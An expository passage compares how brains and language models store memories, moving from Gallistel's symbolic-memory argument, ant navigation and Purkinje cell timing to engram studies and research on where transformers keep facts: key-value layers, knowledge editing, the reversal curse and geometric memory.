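Von der Malsburg designed his nets for knowledge with many parts, such as a face or a sentence. A learned delay is much simpler. In eyeblink conditioning, a rabbit hears a tone 300 milliseconds before a puff of air to its eye, and it learns to blink in time for the puff. Its eyelid is most nearly shut when the puff is due, even if no puff comes. If the delay in training is longer, the rabbit learns to blink later. So training must leave something in the brain that depends on the length of the delay, lasts until the next tone, and controls when the eyelid closes.

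### Calculating with stored values

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the mathematician Adam King argued that a brain must store a duration as a value it can read back, much as a computer stores a number. According to *Cellular computation and cognition*, Gallistel thinks memory contains facts about the world, such as distances, amounts and locations, rather than associations between events. His main reason is that animals seem to calculate with what they remember.

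A desert ant wanders about looking for food, then runs almost straight home across ground it may never have crossed. If someone first carries it a few metres to one side, it runs the same distance in the same direction and misses the nest by those few metres. It must therefore be using a remembered distance and direction. Suppose an ant makes a trip in two legs, with bearings measured clockwise from north. A leg of length d at bearing θ takes it d sin θ to the east and d cos θ to the north:

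| Leg | Distance | Bearing | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 90° | 10 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 330° | −5 m | 8.7 m |
| Total | | | 5 m | 8.7 m |

The nest is √(5² + 8.7²) ≈ 10 m away. The ant is at a bearing of 30° from the nest, so home is in the opposite direction, at 210°. The ant needs to remember only the two totals, not each leg. If it also remembered some seeds 5 m east of the nest, it could subtract its totals from that position and find that the seeds were 8.7 m due south.

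Both calculations use the same stored totals. Gallistel and King conclude that some process must write such values to memory, that the values must persist, and that other processes must be able to read them and combine them by rule. They call the stored values symbols.

Most neuroscientists think that memories depend on changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. Gallistel and King object that the strength of a synapse can't be read as a duration. If each trial strengthens a synapse by an amount inversely proportional to the delay, ten trials with a 0.1-second delay leave it as strong as twenty trials with a 0.2-second delay, so no process could recover the delay from the strength. This is a good argument against storing a duration in one synapse, but a pattern of strengths across many synapses could still distinguish the two cases.

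In 2022, Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues chilled ants into a coma before they ran home. When the ants recovered, they set off in the right direction but didn't run far enough. This would happen if the cold had shrunk both totals by the same fraction. Halving 5 and 8.7, for example, halves the distance but leaves the direction unchanged. The result fits a store of graded amounts better than a store of digits, since damaged digits would often send an ant the wrong way.

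### Training Purkinje cells

The memory for a timed blink depends on Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Each Purkinje cell receives signals from about 200,000 parallel fibres and a single climbing fibre. Parallel fibres carry signals about the tone, and the climbing fibre carries signals about the air puff. The cell normally fires 40 to 80 times a second, which inhibits the neurons that drive the blink. After training, it stops firing shortly before the puff is due, which allows those neurons to drive the blink.

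In the standard account, the tone activates many granule cells, the small neurons from which the parallel fibres come, and different granule cells are most active at different times. When the puff arrives, the climbing fibre's signal weakens the synapses that have just been active. The next time the tone sounds, the Purkinje cell receives less excitation when the puff is due, and it pauses. The delay is therefore stored in the pattern of weakened synapses.

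Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this account by removing timing information from the input. In ferrets whose forebrains had been disconnected, they replaced the usual tone with evenly spaced electrical pulses delivered directly to parallel fibres, and the puff of air with stimulation of the climbing fibre. All the stimulated parallel fibres should then have carried the same regular signal, so no particular synapse marked the end of the delay. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, their firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due, whichever delay they had learned.

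Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, analysed 22 cells trained in this way with delays of 0.15, 0.2 or 0.3 seconds. In 14 of them, the parallel-fibre stimulation continued well past the climbing-fibre signal, so the cells couldn't have used the end of the stimulation as a cue.

They also analysed 106 cells for which the signal was stimulation of a forepaw, with delays from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. The pauses began and ended later in cells trained with longer delays, and their timing varied in proportion. The usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation,

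CoV = σ/μ

where μ is the average time and σ is its standard deviation. For the end of the pause, the CoV was about 0.22 at every delay. If a cell resumed firing after 300 milliseconds on average, the standard deviation would be about 66 milliseconds, and for 150 milliseconds it would be about 33. Timing errors in animals' behaviour grow in the same proportional way. Rabbits' blinks are more precise, with a CoV of about 0.12, but several cells probably control each blink. Averaging n independent cells divides the error by √n, so three or four cells would be enough to close the gap.

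### What the cell might contain

The pause persisted when a drug blocked the effect of the inhibitory neurons that the parallel fibres also excite, which suggests that the timing doesn't come from those neurons. The pause disappeared when researchers blocked mGluR7 receptors where the parallel fibres meet the Purkinje cell. Electrical stimulation also sends signals backwards along the fibres, but Gallistel and colleagues know of no pathway by which these could return to the Purkinje cell with the right timing. The evidence that the interval is stored inside the cell is therefore fairly strong, provided that the pulses were the only signal arriving through the parallel fibres.

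Two findings count against one proposal for how the interval is stored, in which the signal makes the concentration of some substance rise inside the cell and training adjusts how long it takes to reach a threshold. If this were right, longer stimulation should change the response, as Johansson and Hesslow (2014) point out in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*. But a cell trained with a delay of 150 milliseconds gave the same pause whether the pulses lasted 17.5 or 800 milliseconds. The time to threshold should also shift gradually when the delay changes, but the old response fades while a separate one appears at the new time.

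Johansson and Hesslow suggest that a cell makes a selection from a few kinds of molecular timer. Suppose that timers A, B and C produce their strongest responses after 150, 250 and 350 milliseconds. The signal starts a "recorder" molecule, which passes through a series of states, and the climbing fibre's signal activates whichever timers match its current state. Training with a delay of 150 milliseconds might select only A timers. A delay of 215 milliseconds might select two A timers and two B timers, for an average of

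(150 + 150 + 250 + 250) / 4 = 200 milliseconds.

Three kinds of timer could therefore cover many delays, much as three kinds of cone in the eye cover the visible colours. If the recorder does nothing for the first 100 milliseconds, that also explains why cells don't learn to pause after shorter delays. However, nobody has identified these hypothetical timers.

Even if such a mixture of molecules exists, it would only partly meet Gallistel and King's requirements. The cell could write, keep and read the delay, but the only mechanism known to read it is the one that makes the pause. Other neurons receive only the cell's firing, so they could get the delay only by triggering the pause and timing it. An ant has to combine its stored values with one another, and nobody has shown a Purkinje cell's stored delay being used in such a calculation.

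Gallistel and colleagues also argue that a brain must record the delay on the first trial in a form it can read later, or it could never detect that the second delay was the same. Four of ten cells in one of their experiments did seem to pause by the second trial. But a system can learn from repetition without recognising it, because if every trial slightly weakens the same synapses, the changes add up even if nothing compares the trials.

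A fixed delay stored in the Purkinje cell can't fully explain when the cell pauses. *Effect of conditioned stimulus parameters on timing of conditioned purkinje cell responses* reports that the timing of the pause changes immediately when researchers strengthen a signal to the skin or stimulate the fibres that feed the granule cells at a higher frequency. Earlier parts of the circuit might cause this shift, or the input might make the cell's own timer run faster.

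Brain slices allow a more direct test because they contain much less of the surrounding circuit. In *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026) trained Purkinje cells in slices of mouse cerebellum by stimulating parallel fibres for 200 milliseconds and then the climbing fibre. At room temperature, the ten cells that received both signals came to fire less during the parallel-fibre signal, while six cells that received only that signal showed no significant change. But the researchers found no sign that the cells had learned the timing. They suggest that their recordings may have been too short, and cooling could also have affected the cells. The experiment therefore shows that a Purkinje cell can learn to respond to a signal in a slice, but not yet that it can learn a delay there.

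### Memories that light can switch on

Other researchers have looked for engrams, the physical traces of memories, in groups of cells and the connections between them. *What is memory?*, a collection of articles on engrams, reports a clear consensus that engrams lie in specific assemblies of synapses.

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews a method for finding the cells involved. In genetically modified mice, neurons that are active during learning produce a protein that makes them respond to light. The mice receive a shock in one chamber, and the researchers later shine blue light on the tagged cells in a different, harmless chamber. The mice freeze, as they do when they are afraid. Researchers have also tagged cells that were active in a harmless chamber, then reactivated them while shocking the mice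 somewhere else. The mice later froze in the first chamber, although they had never been shocked there.

Light can also bring back memories that seem lost. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice received shocks at 17 days old and later forgot the association, as young mice normally do. When researchers used light to activate the tagged cells at 63 days, the mice froze.

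In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used the method to test whether a memory requires strengthened synapses. Immediately after training, they gave some mice anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. A day later, in the chamber where they had received shocks, these mice froze much less than untreated mice. Their tagged cells also lacked the strengthened synapses found in the tagged cells of untreated mice. The next day, shining light on the tagged cells made both groups freeze about equally. On the third day, without light, the treated mice still showed amnesia in the original chamber.

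Tagged cells in one part of the hippocampus remained more likely to connect to tagged cells in the next part. Ryan's team therefore proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that stronger synapses help ordinary cues trigger its recall. This counts against the idea that synaptic strength stores the memory, but it still places the memory in the connections between cells, whereas Gallistel would place it inside individual cells.

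More recent experiments challenge that conclusion. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* reports that blocking protein production for six hours made artificial recall fail, and that a mixture of two drugs also impaired it. Ryan's treatment may therefore have left some necessary changes intact. But a stronger block could also stop neurons from making the protein that lets researchers activate them, so these experiments have to check that the tagging worked.

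Gallistel and his critics also disagree about whether synapses behave like memories. Gallistel and colleagues say that no measured property of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse, matches learning in behaviour. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* replies that both potentiation and learning have a short stage lasting one or two hours and a longer stage that requires new proteins. This similarity is real, but many processes in cells depend on new proteins, and it doesn't explain how a synapse could store a particular delay. Another objection is that most proteins in synapses have half-lives of only two to five days, according to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*. But a structure can outlast its molecules if the cell keeps replacing them, and a timer made of proteins inside a Purkinje cell would need replacements too.

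The experiments with light reveal little about format. Suppose an engineer finds that applying a current to one component of a music player starts a song. She knows that the component helps to play the song, but not whether the player stores it as a sound wave, a list of notes or instructions for a synthesiser. The component might only open a file stored elsewhere. Freezing is also a very coarse response, since it could come from a detailed memory of the chamber, a proposition that the chamber is dangerous, or a learned link between certain sensations and fear.

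To test a theory about format, researchers would have to alter part of what is stored and predict the effect, as McCoy and colleagues did by editing the vectors in GPT-OSS. If Johansson and Hesslow are right about timers, for example, replacing half of a cell's B timers with A timers should make the cell respond most strongly after about 200 milliseconds instead of 250.

### Keeping time without storing a number

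Neurons might do the ant's arithmetic without anything like written numbers. In 2022, Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon described rows of neurons in fruit flies whose activity forms a wave. The position of the wave's peak represents a direction and its height represents a length, so adding two waves adds the corresponding distances and directions. This shows how a distributed pattern can represent a value that other neurons use. But the neurons tracked the fly's current direction of travel, so the experiment concerns ongoing activity rather than lasting storage.

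A network can also time an interval by passing through a predictable sequence of states, so that its current state indicates how much time has passed. In 2018, Jing Wang, Mehrdad Jazayeri and colleagues trained monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before responding. Activity in part of the frontal cortex followed much the same course in both cases, but more slowly for the longer interval. In artificial networks that the researchers trained on a similar task, the strength of a steady input set the speed of the activity. The input represented the interval as a quantity that another process could in principle read, although the networks didn't count milliseconds.

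Gallistel and colleagues also argue from how quickly animals learn. If food comes every 100 seconds on average, and always 10 seconds after a signal, the ratio of the two times is 10. Animals generally learn faster when this ratio is larger, and doubling both times makes little difference. Gallistel and colleagues infer that the brain stores both durations and divides one by the other. This is a natural explanation, but behaviour can depend on a ratio without anything calculating it. For example, a balance with unequal arms tips according to the ratio of the weights on its two sides without storing any numbers.

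The standard account of the cerebellum also has trouble explaining learning at short delays. *Bidirectional plasticity of purkinje cells matches temporal features of learning* notes that synapses weaken most readily after delays too short for animals to learn a blink. Ferrets' Purkinje cells reliably learned to pause when the delay was at least 150 milliseconds, but when it was 50 milliseconds, their firing increased.

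Recent evidence from mice suggests that the standard account might explain a good deal despite this problem. In *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics*, Koppen, Klinkhamer and colleagues (2026) trained mice with a flash of light followed by a puff of air, and varied the delay from trial to trial. For one group, the delay was 200 or 500 milliseconds on 80% of the trials with a puff, and an intermediate length on the rest. These mice often began to close their eyes, relaxed them, and closed them again, with eyelid closure peaking near 200 and 500 milliseconds. In mice trained with other sets of delays, the activity of many Purkinje cells became broader as the range of delays grew.

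Koppen and colleagues explain this with a model in which granule cells become active at different times after the flash. A puff weakens the synapses that were active in the previous 50 milliseconds, and synapses slowly recover when no puff arrives. Over many trials, the pattern of weakened synapses comes to reflect how often the puff followed each delay. This pattern stores more detail than a single duration, although no individual synapse contains a number.

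The model requires granule cells with suitable timing. In 2022, Gallistel and colleagues knew of no evidence for such cells, but Koppen and colleagues cite recent recordings that support their existence. The behaviour of the mice is consistent with both this model and timers inside the cell, because the flash reached the Purkinje cells through the normal circuit, where both mechanisms could operate. Learning two delays is also consistent with both. Johansson and Hesslow report that Purkinje cells can also pause at two different times after retraining with a new delay, which their proposal explains as two sets of timers in the same cell.

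## Where a language model keeps a fact

Language models are easier to study than Purkinje cells. Researchers can read every weight in a model, change it and run the model again, but nobody can yet replace the timers in a Purkinje cell to test what it stores. Most language models complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Something in their weights produces that answer, and since about 2020 researchers have been trying to find out where it is and what form it takes.

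### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It begins by looking up an embedding vector for each token in a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to every vector:

new vector = old vector + attention + feed-forward

Attention adds information to each token's vector from other vectors, usually only those of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part adds something it computes from that vector alone. After the last layer, the model compares the vector for "of" with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most probable next tokens.

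The vector for "Tower" is the first that can represent the whole name. The vectors that the layers produce are active states, while the model stores its knowledge in the embedding table and the layers' weights. About two thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in the feed-forward layers, so researchers looked there first.

### Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector x by one matrix, K, sets any negative results to zero (the function f), and multiplies what is left by a second matrix, V:

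FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed that each row of a feed-forward layer's first weight matrix is a key and the matching row of the second is its value. The more the layer's input resembles a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output. A key that matched texts about the Eiffel Tower could then have a value that makes "Paris" more probable.

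"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of 160 random keys, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated it most, and they found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to texts about television programmes. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value ranked highest matched the word that came next in the text that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. That is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but still low for a lookup table.

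A typical text activated hundreds of keys per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual values' top predictions, so it came from their sum. We should therefore not expect a single row to hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate individual facts using causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its vectors. Next, they added random noise to the embedding vectors of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". They then reran the noisy version, restoring one original vector at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

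Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more to this effect than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name, and that attention later carries the answer to the end of the sentence.

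To test this, they changed the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. Call it W, and suppose that it turns a key k into a value Wk. To make the key k\* for the Eiffel Tower produce a new value v\* that leads to "Rome", they replace W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer gives now. C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and including it limits the damage to other facts. The whole change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this simple structure to detect which layer someone has edited.

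Here is a version with invented numbers that leaves out C. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1). In the output, the first number favours "Paris" and the second "Rome":

```
    W            change           W′
  1   0          -1   0          0   0
  0   1     +     1   0     =    1   1
```

W maps the Eiffel Tower's key to (1, 0), which represents Paris, while W′ maps it to (0, 1), which represents Rome. The Colosseum's output is still Rome. But suppose the Louvre's key is (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. W maps that key to (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to Paris, but W′ maps it to (0, 1.4), so the edit has also changed the Louvre's location to Rome.

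In practice, editing one fact had little effect on similar subjects. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the new answer and the old one. The new answer was more probable in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text saying that he had invented the first vaccine, so the edit had changed more than one string of words.

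### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing did not locate the fact, so editing a model may be less like overwriting a database record than it appears. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is, edits should work best there. At layer 6, the usual place for edits, success was slightly less likely when tracing pointed to that layer, and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

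A successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. Every layer adds to the same running total, so a layer that contributed little to the answer "Paris" can be edited to add enough support for "Rome" to outweigh the other layers. Tracing finds active states that carry the answer, but an earlier layer may have supplied that information. Feed-forward layers may still store many facts, but successful edits don't prove that they do.

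### Which country the tower is in now

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models get such consequences right. Among edits that had worked, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. For one kind of logical consequence, GPT-J scored 53.8% after edits to random facts but only 5.5% after edits to facts about popular subjects like the Eiffel Tower, which have more related facts to update.

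The models did better when the researchers left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat the method of Meng and colleagues by 29 points on average for LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters. So the models could often work out the consequences of a fact in the prompt, but a change to the weights didn't spread to related facts.

These failures count against the idea that the model stores each fact once and derives the rest when it needs them. A model that has read both "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" many times has little need to derive one from the other. The failures don't count against stored sentences in general, since a theorem prover that has added FALLS(CUP) to its store still has it after ON(CUP, TABLE) is deleted. Researchers were still working on these failures in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple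 Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026).

### Facts that work in one direction

A theorem prover that stores IN(EIFFEL-TOWER, PARIS) can use that line to answer both "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is in Paris?". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models often can't do this. They trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 phrasings of each fact. When the description came first in training, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model failed to produce the name from the description, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

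"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

The small matrix above suggests why. It turns the key for the Eiffel Tower into "Paris", but none of its entries turn "Paris" into the Eiffel Tower. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified transformer, where the two directions use different blocks of a weight matrix, training in one direction leaves the other block at zero. The edits by Meng and colleagues also worked in one direction only.

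But not every sentence should be reversible. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names can produce a false statement. Swapping the names in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris," for example, makes it false. People find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards, so human memory has some one-way links too.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare. They found that also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact, helped. Other fixes hide words throughout a text and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models trained this way and found little sign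 of a single stored fact that works in both directions. The models seemed to store a separate entry for each direction.

Recent models do better, partly because they can reason before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the best models have encoded nearly all of these facts and that the main difficulty is recalling them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't give directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps even with simple questions that need no logical steps. One reason is that writing down related facts helps the model retrieve the answer, although invented facts make errors more likely. A model might answer a reverse question by listing candidates and checking each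 in the forward direction, in which case its answers have improved more than its storage of facts.

### Concepts as directions

Many researchers now look for concepts in the directions of a model's vectors. On this view, adding a particular list of numbers to a vector makes it represent "in Paris", much as McCoy and colleagues added a component to make the lawyer clever. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles to one another. A model can therefore use what is called superposition to represent more concepts than its vectors have numbers, provided that few concepts are active at once.

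In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in five language models. For each relation, they fitted a linear decoder that takes the vector at the last token of a subject's name and predicts the output vector of the answer. On new subjects from a public set of Wikipedia facts, the decoder ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. It worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the models. A vector for "Tower" may therefore often contain "Paris" in a form that a linear decoder can read, whether or not the model retrieves it that way.

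Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and they don't have to specify in advance what each one represents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they amplified the feature, the model's replies constantly mentioned the bridge and even identified the model as the bridge.

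That is good evidence that a direction can represent a landmark and influence what a model writes. It is less informative about facts, because a feature for the bridge needn't include which city the bridge is in. The method also misses some of what a model knows. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the keys and values already in a feed-forward layer are almost as easy to interpret as the features. Being easy to interpret is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units.

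### How many weights a fact needs

Researchers can measure how much a model stores without knowing how it stores it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. They measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the help of the trained model. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

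How much a model stores per parameter depends on the task. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses models' factual knowledge to estimate their undisclosed sizes.

We can use these figures to estimate how much capacity a model needs to store the Eiffel Tower's location. If the tower could be in any of 10,000 equally likely cities, the answer contains log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes the capacity of about seven parameters, not counting what the model needs to recognise the name. If one landmark in a hundred is in Paris, the answer contains only 6.6 bits and takes the capacity of three or four parameters. But the fact is not stored in any particular seven weights.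 The matrix that Meng and colleagues edited in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, about ten million, and these weights also help to produce many other facts.

A language model also lacks the capacity to store a complete transcript of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens.

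### A lookup table or a geometry

These measurements fit the idea that a model stores facts as a table of separate associations, which needs more weights to hold more facts. Researchers still use this account. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), for example, cites work showing that the number of facts a shallow transformer can store is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. But *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often store associations in another way.

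Let Φ(u) be the vector for an item u. In an associative memory, the model's score for v as the item that follows u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Here the vectors are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W contains the list of pairs. In a geometric memory, the score is simply

Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In a geometric memory, the positions of the vectors contain the associations, so there is no separate list of them. For example, if a model has learned to associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris and Paris with France, the Eiffel Tower might be at (0.9, 0.1), France at (0.8, 0.2) and Italy at (0.1, 0.9). The tower's score with each country is the dot product of their vectors, which is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for France and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for Italy. France scores higher even if the model never saw it together with the tower. In that case, an associative memory would give both countries a score near zero.

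Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which kind of memory models learn, using a network of points shaped like metro lines that all leave from one central station. The model learned every link between neighbouring stations and, for three quarters of the lines, which first stop leads to which terminus. They then tested whether it could name the first stop when given the terminus of one of the other lines. A model that stored the links as a table would have to chain as many as ten lookups without examples of the intermediate steps, which should be extremely hard to learn. Yet accuracy reached 100% in some tests and remained well above chance on networks of up to 50,000 stations. Stations on the same line had ended up with similar vectors, so the model could pick the first stop whose vector best matched that of the terminus.

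The geometry appeared even when the model learned only the links. The model didn't need a geometry to do this, since similar networks could learn the links as a table when the researchers froze the vectors. A table was also faster to learn, taking two training steps on small examples where a geometry took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to gradient-based training, which tends to favour broad patterns of connection, but they can explain it only in very simple networks. Geometry doesn't remove the reversal problem, since the large networks needed each link in both directions during training. All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks.

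Ravfogel and colleagues added relations, such as birthplace and occupation, and trained a one-layer transformer on 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 random facts each. The vector for each subject became roughly a sum of the vectors for its answers, and the feed-forward layer learned to pick out the one that answered the question. They then froze the trained layers and gave the subjects new vectors containing new facts. The layers retrieved many of these facts without further training, so they were working as a general selector rather than as a list of facts.

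When the vectors were too short, 78–84% of the errors were answers about the right subject but the wrong relation, like answering "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with the name of its builder. Models with fixed random vectors made this mistake much less often. Real language models may work differently, though. "Eiffel Tower" is several tokens, so it has no single entry in the embedding table, and earlier layers would have to assemble its vector.

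### A database, a map or neither

Language models resemble a database in that the right cue often retrieves an exact answer, and researchers can replace that answer while leaving most others unchanged. But a model can retrieve some facts easily in only one direction, much as a phone book makes it quick to find a person's number from their name but slow to find the name from the number. In a store of sentences, every fact about Paris contains the same symbol for Paris, so a program can find a fact by starting from either of the things it relates.

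The geometric memory is more like a map, because it shows relations that nobody entered one by one. Sometimes it even maps physical places. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's vectors. But such a map is closer to one of Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces than to a picture in Kosslyn's sense, because its dimensions needn't correspond to directions on the ground, and the model can get from the Eiffel Tower to France without passing through the points in between.

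Each weight in a language model is used for many facts, as in the past-tense network, and an edit in almost any layer can change an answer. A model may also give a fact only after it has written several sentences about related things, whereas a database record is either there or not.

Large models probably use both tables and geometry, and a version of Ravfogel and colleagues' test could show how much they use each. Researchers would change only the vector at "Tower", so that it represents a tower in Rome, and leave the later layers unchanged. If the model computes the tower's other properties from that vector, its answers about the country and the local language should change too. If it stores those properties as separate associations, its answer for the city would change to Rome, but its answer for the country would still be France.
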